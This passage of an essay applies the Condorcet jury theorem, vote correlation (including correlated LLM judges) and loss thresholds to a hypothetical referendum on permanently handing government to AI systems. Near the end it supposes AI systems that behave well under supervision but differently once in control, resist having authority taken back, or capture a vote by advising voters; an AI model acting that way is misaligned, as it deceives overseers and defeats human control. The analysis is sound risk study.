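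Adding more judges would hardly help, because five models already give 1.96 effective votes and no panel with this correlation can exceed 2.6. Mixing developers did not help much either. Correlations were about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46, while changes in wording did not change it.

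Kohli also tried to improve the panel's accuracy by weighting the votes. Dawid and Skene's standard algorithm, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, much as Poisson's equations do for three judges, scored 70.7%, slightly below a simple majority. Weighting each model by its accuracy on questions with known answers reached only 72.2%. On two similar sets of questions and a fourth test, in which the models chose the better of two responses, the panel had between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes, and the best single model beat the majority each time.

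Some of this correlation may come from the answer key. When many annotators disagreed, the majority label can be debatable, and models that share another defensible reading would count as making the same error. This can explain only part of the result, because the panel of nine models was still worth just 2.67 votes on questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed. The models also have newer successors, whose correlations could differ.

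Sasahara and colleagues suggest looking for correlation without an answer key by checking whether a panel splits less often than independent voters would. They warn that easy questions and unequal accuracy also reduce splits, so a shortfall is evidence of dependence only if it remains after accounting for both. They cite disagreement rates of 16% to 38% between pairs of leading models on multiple-choice tests. Such a rate alone is little evidence for or against dependence, since two independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time would disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions.

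Good measurements on people are scarcer. Kohli drew ten human labels at a time from the same annotations and found that ten people's votes were equivalent to 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes on the three sets of sentence questions, which correspond to correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. The true correlations are probably higher, because the answer key is the majority of the same annotators, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as the right answer.

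The 225 American juries give a similar value. A correlation of 0.14 makes twelve jurors equivalent to 4.8 independent votes. That estimate relies on the beta distribution and on the assumption that most juries lean toward the correct verdict.

For people who judge the same evidence, a correlation of 0.1 is a more realistic guess than 0.01, and at 0.1 the referendum's 52% majority has only slightly better than an even chance of being right. Nobody has measured the correlation between millions of voters on a question whose answer later became known, so the guess for the referendum is based on much smaller groups.

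## How large a majority an irreversible decision needs

Whether to act on a majority's answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right, and on how much harm it would do to act on a wrong answer or reject a right one. A majority that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, like the one in the referendum, may be good enough for choosing the date of a festival, but not for deciding to flood a valley.

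### Two losses and a threshold

Suppose engineers have voted on whether a new dam will hold, and an official must decide whether to fill the reservoir. She could fill it behind a dam that fails, or leave it empty behind a sound one. Let L be the loss from acting wrongly and G the loss from wrongly holding back, each measured against what the right choice would have brought. If P is the posterior probability that the dam will hold, filling the reservoir costs (1 − P) × L on average, and leaving it empty costs P × G. Filling it is at least as good a choice when

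P ≥ L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, c. Equivalently, the posterior odds must be at least L to G. If a collapse would be 1,000 times as bad as a needlessly empty reservoir, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

This explains why the two engineers voted differently on filling the reservoir, though both gave the dam a 90% chance of holding. At those odds of 9 to 1, the engineer who voted to fill it must have thought a collapse less than nine times as bad as an empty reservoir, and the other must have thought it more than nine times as bad.

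Irreversibility raises L, because a mistake that nobody can undo keeps doing harm. But sometimes holding back is the irreversible mistake. List notes that failing to treat an ill patient may be worse than treating a healthy one, if the treatment has no harmful side effects. If failing to treat is nine times as bad, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of illness is above 0.1. With an even prior and independent tests that are each right 60% of the time, the probability is still above 0.1 when the tests against the illness outnumber those for it by five.

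### Condorcet's and Laplace's standards

The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and Benjamin Franklin raised the number to a hundred. If these numbers are read as loss ratios, a conviction requires a probability of guilt of at least 0.909 for Blackstone and 0.990 for Franklin.

Condorcet wanted far more certainty. He set a minimum probability of 144,767/144,768, or 0.999993, that a citizen would not be falsely convicted. As Daston (2007) explains in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, he looked for a risk so small that anyone would take it without a second thought, such as crossing from Dover to Calais in calm weather in a sound boat with a competent crew. He had no reliable figures for the crossing, so he used mortality tables. The chance of dying within a week differs very slightly between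 people of nearly the same age, such as 39 and 40, and he took that difference as his negligible risk. In a separate argument, he considered the chances of acquitting the guilty and of condemning the innocent together. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Concorcet, Marquis de*, Laplace took up this approach, and it later inspired Jerzy Neyman's theory of tests with two kinds of error.

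If we use that figure as the threshold for a single verdict, with an even prior, the majority needs a lead of 30 votes when jurors are right 60% of the time and 11 when they are right 75% of the time. Twelve jurors can't produce a lead of exactly 11, so a jury of 12 who are each right 75% of the time would have to be unanimous. A court with this threshold also acts as if one wrongful conviction were as bad as nearly 145,000 wrongful acquittals. Condorcet's argument about boats and ages doesn't justify that ratio. Daston also objects that the argument assumes people treat equally small risks alike, but psychologists have found that they don't, as when they prefer driving to flying.

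Laplace asked whether the proof against the accused was strong enough that citizens had less to fear from the courts' errors than from the crimes that would follow if a guilty man went free, both his own and those of others encouraged by his impunity. He thought this question was almost always impossible to answer, because nobody can measure exactly how probable the offence is or how probable it needs to be to convict. Still, he wanted stronger proof for a death sentence than for a few months in prison, and he called the impossibility of correcting mistaken verdicts the strongest argument against the death penalty.

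He did commit himself to a number of votes, recommending that French juries convict only with at least nine of twelve. On his formula, the odds that the majority is right are 6.5 to 1 after an 8–4 vote and about 21 to 1 after 9–3. Someone who rejects the first and accepts the second is treating a wrongful conviction as between 6.5 and 21 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Blackstone's ten falls within this range, while Condorcet's ratio is about 7,000 times its upper end. (Laplace counted convictions on too little proof as errors even if the accused was guilty, so his implied ratio for innocent people is higher.)

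### The margin that meets a threshold

For independent voters of known and equal competence, List derives the lead that brings the posterior up to any threshold:

m ≥ [log(c/(1 − c)) + log((1 − r)/r)] / log(p/(1 − p))

The first logarithm is of L/G, the second measures how strongly the prior counts against the proposition, and the denominator is the weight of one vote. Suppose jurors are right 60% of the time, the prior probability of guilt is 0.001, and the court requires a posterior of 0.99. A lead of about 17 votes brings the odds of guilt to even, and about 11.3 more votes raise the probability to 0.99. The jury therefore needs a lead of 29 votes.

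A 29–0 vote meets this requirement, and so does a vote of 315–285 in a jury of 600, where the majority has only 52.5%. (An even number of jurors cannot produce a lead of exactly 29, so the 600 need a lead of 30.) With fewer than 29 jurors, no verdict could justify a conviction. List's table gives the required lead for other values:

| Competence | Prior 0.001, threshold 0.99 | Prior 0.001, threshold 0.999 | Even prior, threshold 0.99 | Even prior, threshold 0.999 |
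|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 288 | 346 | 115 | 173 |
| 0.55 | 58 | 69 | 23 | 35 |
| 0.60 | 29 | 35 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The prior of 0.001 suits a person picked at random from the population. Poisson's estimate for people on trial was 0.64. With that prior, jurors who are right 75% of the time need a lead of 4 votes to reach a threshold of 0.99, while they need 11 with a prior of 0.001.

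In this model, higher stakes raise the required lead only slightly. When voters are right 60% of the time, making a wrong action ten times worse adds fewer than six votes to it. With an even prior, a lead of 35 would justify acting even if acting wrongly were a million times as bad as wrongly holding back. Few people would take such a risk on a vote of 5,000,018 to 4,999,982, and their reluctance is reasonable if they doubt that the votes are independent.

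### Margin rules and proportion rules

Most supermajority rules fix a proportion, such as two thirds, but List argues that fixed proportions have no basis in the classical model. His first test is whether a rule applies the same standard of proof to groups of every size, which a fixed lead does. For jurors who are right 60% of the time, a prior of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.99, the required lead is 29 votes. That lead corresponds to a majority of 79% in a group of 50, 64.5% in a group of 100 and about 51.5% in a group of 1,000. A two-thirds rule is therefore too lax for the group of 50 and far too strict for the group of 1,000.

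List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, applies this to the United States Constitution, which requires three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. With the original 13 states, that meant ten, a lead of seven. With 50 states, it means 38, a lead of 26. If the purpose of the rule is to avoid bad amendments, and each state is as good a judge as before, 29 states would now provide more than the original lead. (List gives the original lead as five, which is the lead that nine states would have.)

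His second test is whether a rule finds the truth in large groups. If voters are right 60% of the time, about 60% of a large group will vote for a true proposition, so it will fail under a two-thirds rule. The table gives the chance that a true proposition passes under that rule and under one that requires a lead of 12, which is the lead needed for 0.99 with an even prior:

| Group size | Two-thirds rule | Lead of 12 |
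|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.00001 | nearly 1 |

List proves more generally that if competence is above one half but below the required proportion, the chance that a true proposition passes falls to zero as the group grows. If the rule instead requires a fixed lead in votes, that chance rises to one. When competence is between one half and two-thirds, a two-thirds rule almost never leads a large group to a wrong action, but only because it blocks nearly all propositions, whether true or false.

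The one exception is when voters' competence p falls with group size n according to p = 1/(1 + e^(−k/n)), for some constant k. List's 2003 paper proves that the proportion alone determines the posterior if and only if this holds. Each vote then has a weight of k/n, as if a fixed amount of evidence were divided equally among the voters. With k = 10, competence is 0.70 in a group of 12 and 0.525 in a group of 100, and a two-thirds majority in either is right with probability 0.966 if the prior is even. With k = 5 and the same prior, even a unanimous vote reaches only 0.993, so no tally can meet a threshold of 0.999.

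Competence might fall in this way if people try less hard when their vote matters less, and Condorcet expected voters in very large assemblies to be wrong more often than right on many questions. But List does not claim that any real group follows the exact formula. If one did, its members' competence would approach one half too quickly for Condorcet's theorem to hold, and a large group would almost never reach a two-thirds majority, whatever the truth was.

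### Correlated votes bring the proportion back

The case for a fixed lead depends on independent votes. When votes are correlated, the likelihood ratio in a large electorate depends only on the share, so a rule that states a proportion has the right form after all. A lead of 29 among ten million voters is then worth almost nothing. The right proportion, however, varies enormously with the correlation. For an average competence of 0.55, an even prior and the beta distribution used earlier, the majority needs these shares:

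| Confidence threshold | Loss ratio L/G | Share needed, ρ = 0.01 | Share needed, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 55.5% | 92.0% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 61.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 66.8% | 99.95% |

If the correlation is 0.01, a two-thirds majority almost exactly meets a threshold of 0.999. If it is 0.1, which is more realistic, a two-thirds majority is right with probability 0.65. At that correlation, in a referendum with ten million voters, meeting a threshold of 0.99 would allow at most about 60,000 votes against the proposition, and meeting 0.999 would allow fewer than 5,000.

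Under these assumptions, fewer than one true proposition in ten million would get 99.4% of the vote, so there may be no achievable majority large enough for an irreversible decision. Small groups do no better. A unanimous jury of 12 has only a 0.78 probability of being right, and a group would need about 660 members, all in agreement, to reach 0.99. Even these figures are optimistic, because votes this lopsided are also the most likely to come from a fault that pushed everyone the same way.

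In the model of a jury with shared evidence, requiring a larger majority may add no protection. Dietrich and List show that in a very large jury, a guilty vote by a share close to the jurors' individual competence is as strong evidence of guilt as a unanimous vote. If jurors read the evidence correctly 70% of the time, about 70% will vote guilty when the evidence points to guilt, whether or not it is misleading. With an even prior and a loss ratio of 1,000 to 1, acting on their verdict is justified only if such evidence is misleading in no more than about 1 in 1,000 cases.

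### Other reasons for a supermajority

A supermajority rule may have purposes unrelated to finding the truth. List points out that a two-thirds rule gives a veto to any minority of more than a third, which protects people whom a bare majority might harm. It can also make a decision more legitimate, because a large part of the group has endorsed it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted votes on serious matters to come closer to unanimity than votes on everyday ones, and List cites Weirich's interpretation that he wanted this partly for political stability.

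A stable majority matters more when a decision is permanent. In the referendum, the result would have changed if slightly more than 200,000 of the ten million voters had switched sides. If opinion later shifts that much, voters can change a reversible policy but remain bound by an irreversible one, so it is reasonable to ask for a majority that is unlikely to disappear within a year.

These reasons hold even where no right answer exists, and they do not make the majority's answer more probable. Falling short of a supermajority is also not evidence against the proposition. If 60% of the engineers vote that a dam will hold and the rule requires two thirds, the official should leave the reservoir empty, but she would be wrong to report that the engineers found the dam unsafe. Their vote makes it more probable that the dam is sound, unless they are known to lean towards "yes".

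Supermajority rules can also count the same caution twice. If each engineer votes "yes" only when she is 99.9% sure, her vote already reflects how bad a collapse would be, and requiring two thirds of such votes adds more caution, in an amount nobody has calculated. The official can avoid this by asking each engineer whether the dam is more likely than not to hold and applying the threshold to the posterior probability herself.

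### Waiting for information

If the official leaves the reservoir empty this year, she can usually fill it next year, but filling it now could cause a collapse that she can't reverse. Suppose the loss is 100 if the dam collapses, 10 if a sound dam is never used, and 1 if a sound dam is used a year late. If she must choose now between filling the reservoir and abandoning it, she should fill it only if the probability that the dam is sound exceeds 100/110, or 0.909. If a survey next year will settle whether the dam is sound, she can wait for it and lose at most the year's use, so the threshold for filling now rises to 100/101, or 0.990. With a posterior of 0.95, she should fill it in the first case and wait in the second.

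Waiting is valuable only if new information will come. If no survey is coming, the probability will still be 0.95 next year, and the argument for waiting one more year would apply again every year until the delays added up to the whole loss of 10.

Information is also worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the loss ratio is 1,000:1, the dam has a 90% chance of holding, and a survey gives the right answer 95% of the time. A favourable result raises the odds that the dam will hold from 9:1 to 171:1, still below the 1,000:1 required. The official would leave the reservoir empty whatever the survey found, so paying for this survey alone would be a waste. A second, independent survey with the same reliability could make both worthwhile, because two favourable results would raise the odds to about 3,200:1.

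Waiting can also do harm. Laplace described courts that kept an accused person in custody when the proof was strong but insufficient, hoping more would emerge. He reported that the countries that most valued individual liberty had rejected the practice as arbitrary and open to abuse.

### Voting again

Delaying a decision to hold a second vote takes little effort, but the second vote often provides no new information. If the 14 advisers who split 8–6 vote again on the same evidence and split 8–6 again, the probability that the majority is right is still 0.845, because the second vote only repeats the first. Adding the two counts would give a lead of four and an incorrect probability of 0.967. If the advisers have seen new evidence between the votes, the observer should use the second count alone, since it already reflects what they knew the first time.

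New voters help somewhat, even if they see the same evidence. Suppose that the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time, that jurors read it correctly 70% of the time, and that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. If a jury of 12 votes 8–4 for guilt, the defendant is guilty with probability 0.874. If a second jury hears the same evidence and also votes 8–4 for guilt, the probability rises to 0.899, just below the 0.9 ceiling set by the evidence. If the second jury instead hears independent evidence that is equally reliable and votes the same way, the probability rises to 0.980.

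If nothing has changed since the first referendum, a second one only measures the same public opinion again. With a correlation of 0.1, a 60% majority is right with probability 0.59, and a second 60% vote soon afterwards would not change that probability. Even if each referendum drew on entirely new sources, so that the odds multiplied, it would take 19 of them, all with 60% for the same answer, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1.

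Laplace applied similar reasoning to appeals, suggesting that an appeal court should need a majority of at least two votes to overturn a lower court's judgment. If the lower court consisted of one judge, as competent as each judge on appeal, a lead of one vote against his ruling would only cancel out his vote. A lead of two would make his ruling more likely wrong than right, but only if the two courts had not relied on the same lying witness.

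## Reading a vote on an irreversible AI question

Suppose a country with ten million voters holds a referendum on permanently transferring final authority over its major public decisions, such as the budget, policing and defence, to AI systems. People in the AI industry already argue about something similar. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. If the referendum passed, how confident should anyone be that the transfer was safe?

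### The proposition on the ballot

The ballot has one question, but a voter must settle several others to answer it. Some have right answers, such as whether the systems would keep acting as promised once nobody could overrule them, and whether a later government could take the authority back. Others are value judgments, such as how much prosperity would make up for the loss of self-government, or how much risk this generation may take on behalf of the next. On these, a majority of any size shows what people want, but it isn't evidence that their answer is true or false.

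A yes vote mixes the two kinds of question, so a 52% result is compatible with very different beliefs. Perhaps 80% of voters expect the systems to act as promised, and 65% of those want the transfer. Perhaps only 52% expect it, and all of them want the transfer. Or perhaps 40% expect it and vote yes, while another 12% doubt it but vote yes because they have lost patience with politicians. The total alone doesn't show whether most voters trust the systems, but two separate ballot questions would.

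The tally is therefore meant to support a narrower claim than the question on the ballot, namely that these systems would keep acting as promised once in control. The calculations below assume that everyone who votes yes thinks this claim is true and everyone who votes no thinks it is false. In a real vote, people's values would also affect their choices, so the tally would usually be weaker evidence.

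Whether anyone could undo the transfer is a separate question, and it affects the size of the loss. Suppose that handing control to untrustworthy systems causes a loss of 1,000 if nobody can reverse it and 10 if somebody can, and that needlessly refusing causes a loss of 1. If reversal is impossible, handing over control is justified only when confidence that the systems are trustworthy exceeds 0.999. A 90% chance of reversing a bad transfer cuts its expected loss to 109, but lowers that threshold only to 0.991.

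Even that 90% would be hard to justify, because we need the chance of reversal when the systems have turned out badly, and those are the systems most likely to resist. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by two American lawmakers, Sanders and Casar, counts as superintelligence any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A country that gave its government to such a system could not rely on regaining control.

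### Four possible results

A threshold of 0.99 means counting a wrong transfer as 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. Many people would set it higher for a permanent loss of control, so a result that misses 0.99 is too weak. The table gives the probability that the proposition is true after ten million votes by voters with an average competence of 0.55. The prior is even except in the last row.

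| Assumption | 52% yes | 60% yes | 80% yes | 95% yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| Independent voters, with a 10% chance that they are worse than chance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlated votes, ρ = 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| Correlated votes, ρ = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| ρ = 0.1, and voters lean 15 points towards yes | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
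| ρ = 0.1, with a prior of 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

If the voters were independent, any of the four results would easily clear the threshold. But ten million independent voters would almost never produce any of these results, so this row is useful only for comparison.

If there is a 10% probability that voters do worse than chance, the probability that the majority is right is at most 0.90, whatever the margin, and it is lower for the close 52% vote. That probability can reach 0.99 only if the probability that voters do worse than chance is 1% or less.

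With ρ = 0.01, the usual intuition about majorities works well. A 52% vote is weak evidence, a 60% vote falls just short of the threshold, and an 80% vote easily clears it.

With ρ = 0.1, none of the four results is enough, and the yes side would need 99.4% of the vote. The 52% vote barely changes the observer's initial estimate, and the 95% vote leaves a 7% chance that the country has handed itself over to systems that won't keep their promises.

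The lean toward yes raises the expected yes vote from 55% to 70% if the proposition is true, and from 45% to 60% if it is false. A two-thirds majority is then almost exactly neutral evidence, so majorities of 52% and 60% are evidence against the transfer they approve. The lean might come from a hopeful campaign, dislike of the sitting government, or a question worded to sound like modernisation.

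An observer with a prior of 0.1 should hardly change her mind after a 52% vote, and after an 80% vote she should still think the proposition is probably false. To act, she would need a yes vote of about 99.95%, or no more than about 5,300 votes against. A prior of 0.9 gives probabilities of 0.91, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99 for the four results. Even with this prior, she could act only on the 95% vote, and most of her confidence would come from the prior.

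Holding the vote more than once also gives a false proposition more chances to pass, and a country that votes yes cannot reverse the decision at a later vote. Suppose the proposition is false, ρ is 0.1, and fresh influences shape opinion each time. The yes side then wins any one referendum with probability 0.38 and at least one out of ten with probability 0.99. Someone who weighs only the vote that passed ignores the evidence from the earlier rejections.

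### What the public thinks of advanced AI

The choice between these assumptions depends partly on how competent voters are, and the figures are sensitive to competence. If average competence were 0.60, with ρ still at 0.1, the four results would give 0.54, 0.67, 0.92 and 0.995, and a 95% yes would pass the threshold. Nobody can measure voters' competence on this question by checking their answers, because no country has made this transfer and learned how it went.

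Opinion polls instead measure public support. In September 2026, Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely American voters on the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that over half of US voters in another poll opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

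These answers are about policy, so they don't show how often people are right about the behaviour of an AI system, but they do suggest that the public would have leaned towards no in 2026. That makes a yes vote stronger evidence, because it goes against the voters' inclination, as when a shareholder votes against her own company's drug. If the 15-point lean in the table ran towards no instead, the four results would give probabilities of 0.67, 0.73, 0.87 and 0.96, all still below 0.99.

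Some of this opposition may be an evidence-based judgment that the systems are dangerous, rather than a lean. If so, that part counts against the proposition before anyone holds a referendum. A poll on whether to ban something can't separate such judgments from a lean.

### How far the wording matters

The answers also depend on how the alternatives are worded. The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, published a poll alongside it. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. A comment under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, gives more of the wording. The 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, while the 5% supported a status quo of "fast, unregulated development".

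Few people choose an option with that name, but when Data for Progress described a specific bill to respondents, 25% opposed it. The two polls asked different questions of different samples about a year apart, so wording can't explain the whole gap between 5% and 25%. Still, opponents of restriction look like a tiny fringe in one poll and a quarter of the electorate in the other, and campaigners can quote whichever poll suits their case.

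The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. Sanders and Casar define it as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Supporters of a city ordinance in Bloomington, Indiana, used the word for technology "vastly outperforming any human" that can also improve itself. A system could meet the lawmakers' definition and fall far short of the Bloomington one, so two people who agree on all the facts could answer a poll question differently because they understand the word differently.

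The phrases "major public decisions" and "act as promised" would cause the same trouble in a referendum on transferring control. Suppose that wording and campaigning together can shift the yes vote by an unknown amount, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If voters are otherwise independent and average 55% yes when yes is right and 45% when it is wrong, a 52% yes vote gives a probability of 0.55 that yes is right, and a 60% vote gives 0.73. An observer could reduce the shift by asking random samples of voters the question in several forms before the vote. If the majority changes sides with the phrasing, she should give it little weight.

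### Disagreement among the experts

Voters might take a prior from experts, but the experts disagree widely. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told readers in September 2026 that present models carry low risk, but put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in the field, estimates a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Wang thinks a good outcome is possible, but probably not on the industry's "default path".

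These estimates are for AI development in general, not for systems that a government has chosen and tested, and they leave out failures less drastic than extinction. Read loosely, they allow a prior of at most 0.8 or 0.9 that the systems would act as promised, and a pessimist could defend a much lower one. With ρ = 0.1, an 80% yes vote would raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.28 and a prior of 0.9 to 0.97. The experts' disagreement therefore creates more uncertainty than ten million ballots remove.

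Experts also disagree about whether superintelligence already exists. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, told Indiana Public Media that he thinks AI has already reached the level the Bloomington ordinance forbids (*Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026). He compared the ordinance to a ban on drugs that are "too strong". Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the ordinance, described superintelligence as something still to be avoided.

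An observer who takes her prior from the experts must also avoid counting their opinion twice. If most voters read the same experts before voting, the tally already reflects that opinion.

### Where voters would get their information

In the opinion-leader model, a correlation of ρ = 0.01 means that people take their answer from one shared source one time in ten, and ρ = 0.1 means about one time in three. The correlation is lower when people follow several independent sources. If voters follow some source half the time and divide equally among five, ρ is 0.05. It would take 25 such sources to bring it down to 0.01.

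It is hard to imagine twenty-five independent sources on whether a particular AI system will keep its promises. Most of the evidence would probably come from the company that built the system and the few outsiders it gave access. Newspapers that quote the same test results are not separate sources.

People also hear about such evidence through a small number of channels. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) points to Elon Musk's control over what an algorithm shows 600 million users of X, and to the AI products through which people will search, learn and vote. If voters ask AI models how to vote, the models become another shared source of information, and Kohli found that different models often make the same mistakes. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman describes how political players and advocacy groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives,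 gather signatures and persuade voters.

Spending on persuasion doesn't always work. Candidates spent up to $40 million on advertisements about data centres in the 2026 American elections, according to KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026). AI firms put millions of dollars into races in Ohio, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and Ohio's voters then restricted data centres in most of the places that voted on them. People can check what advertisers tell them about data centres against what they know of their own electricity bills and fields, but they have no similar way to check claims about how an AI system would behave in power.

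For these reasons ρ = 0.1 is a more realistic guess than 0.01, and the true figure could be higher for a question this remote from daily experience. In 2026 the lean would probably have been towards no. By the time a government was confident enough to hold the referendum, the lean might be towards yes.

### What proposals for public consent ask for

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in *prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It gives no number for either condition and does not specify a vote. Nobody who campaigns on the issue has proposed using a public vote to determine whether AI is safe.

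It is sensible for scientists to answer the question that has a right answer and for the public to say whether it wants the result, but we then have to judge how likely a majority of scientists is to be right. Suppose scientists are right about such systems 65% of the time on average, with a correlation of 0.1 between their votes. If 80% of a large group call a system safe, the probability that they are right is 0.98, compared with 0.78 if scientists are right 55% of the time on average. The gain comes entirely from assuming that scientists know more than the public, and it disappears if the evidence they share is misleading. For example, if a system behaves well during testing but differently once it is in control, every scientist who relies on the tests will be wrong.

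Rollo's draft of Bloomington's ordinance would have allowed repeal only if 95% of eligible voters agreed. RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, says the ban can be lifted only if scientists agree that the technology is safe to 99.9999% certainty and more than 95% of registered voters then vote yes. The piece presents the 95% rule as part of the law, but Indiana Public Media reports that the council removed it before passing the ordinance.

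With ρ = 0.1 and an even prior, a 95% yes vote gives a probability of 0.93 that the majority is right, far short of 0.999999. Reaching that level by votes alone would allow only about two noes in ten million. This gap doesn't matter if voters are asked to consent rather than to certify safety, but the 95% rule then has another defect, because it counts people who stay home as noes. A turnout of 95% or less would defeat repeal even if every ballot said yes.

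A rule like this also protects a ban, which a country could lift later with little loss, from a temporary majority. In the hypothetical referendum, it would keep voters from making the irreversible choice too easily. But voters may not like such rules. In 2026 North Dakota and South Dakota voters defeated proposals to require 60% for constitutional amendments, and Utah voters defeated the same requirement for tax initiatives, according to Edwards in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*.

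In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the philosopher Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members would have time to study the question, which could raise their competence, and its independence from the companies would remove one shared source of error. But the members would still hear the same witnesses, and if that testimony were misleading, a nearly unanimous vote would be no more likely to be right than a 70–30 split.

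Critics who say that nobody consulted the public are mostly concerned with consent. The Daily Maverick columnist objects that "no referendum was held" before companies deployed AI systems across billions of lives. The column also quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that six people are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. A vote can address this complaint even when it is poor evidence that the majority is right. A majority against the transfer is also a sufficient reason to refuse it, because refusing requires far less confidence than going ahead.

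### Public votes on AI so far

The public votes so far have been about data centres. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose by roughly two to one to restrict future data centres. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) calls the measure the first of its kind. Five more local votes before November also favoured limits. On 3 November, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to decide three more in December.

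The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where 75% of voters rejected restrictions. Each town voted on its own land, water and power, so the 40–1 tally is not a verdict on AI or on any other single proposition. Towns that differ in their need for jobs could reach opposite answers and all be right. A June Reuters/Ipsos poll, which KJZZ cites, found that 77% of Americans were concerned about data centres raising electricity costs, so many of these voters were probably thinking of their bills.

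Most of these decisions are also reversible, because a town that regrets blocking a data centre can still allow one later. Three of the Maine measures are six-month moratoriums. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can overturn it, according to The New Republic.

The closest thing to a vote on superintelligence itself was Bloomington's, in which only council members voted. On 4 November the seven members present passed the ban unanimously. If they were jurors with a competence of 0.55 and a correlation of 0.1, a 7–0 vote would be right with probability 0.71. But Rollo conceded that the city couldn't enforce the ban, and said he hoped hundreds of other cities would copy it and force higher levels of government to act. A member could vote for such an ordinance to send a signal while doubting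 much of what it implies, so the count is a poor guide to what the seven believed. Two weeks later Mayor Kerry Thomson said she would veto it, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026). She acknowledged the risks of AI but objected that the ordinance left questions about enforcement open and might require monitoring private digital activity.

### Would a 95% yes be enough?

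Someone who trusts a lopsided vote can argue that the public would have had to change its mind a great deal to produce it. In 2026, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted advanced AI held back. If 95% of such a public later voted to give AI systems control, people who distrust one another and follow different news would have had to agree. On this argument, the likeliest explanation is that the question had become easy because the systems had spent decades advising governments and had kept their word. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the question has become so easy that between 90% and 100% of voters get it right, and that otherwise the ρ = 0.1 model holds. The probability that a 95% yes vote is right is then 0.9998.

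The AI systems' record of good advice comes from systems under supervision. The proposition is about what they would do once nobody could overrule them, and no amount of experience with supervised systems tests that directly. If such experience is misleading even one time in ten, then with an even prior the probability that the majority is right is at most 0.90, however easy the question looks to the voters. When the experience is misleading, they would all draw the same reasonable but wrong conclusion from it.

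A very large majority can be a reason to distrust the vote. On an open question, with ρ = 0.1, the yes side almost never gets 95%, whether the proposition is true or false, so even a small chance that somebody has captured the vote can make capture a better explanation of that result. The captor might be a government that controls the news, or the AI systems themselves if people rely on them for voting advice. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the vote is captured, in which case the yes share falls anywhere between 90% and 100% regardless of the truth. The probability that the proposition is true after a 95% yes vote then drops from 0.93 to 0.55. After an 80% yes vote it stays at 0.78, because a captured vote would have produced a larger majority. As in the biased identity parade, a result with some visible opposition can be better evidence than a nearly unanimous one.

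This objection holds only if an honest 95% majority is nearly impossible, which is true only if the question is still hard. With a 1% chance of capture and a 50% chance that the question has become easy, the probability is 0.98. The odds are roughly the chance that the question is easy divided by the chance that somebody captured the vote, here about 50 to 1. Observers can estimate the chance of capture better by checking whether opponents campaigned freely, whether independent officials wrote the question and counted the ballots, and whether voters had sources that neither the government nor the systems' makers controlled. If these checks reduced the chance of capture to one in a thousand, the probability would rise to 0.998.

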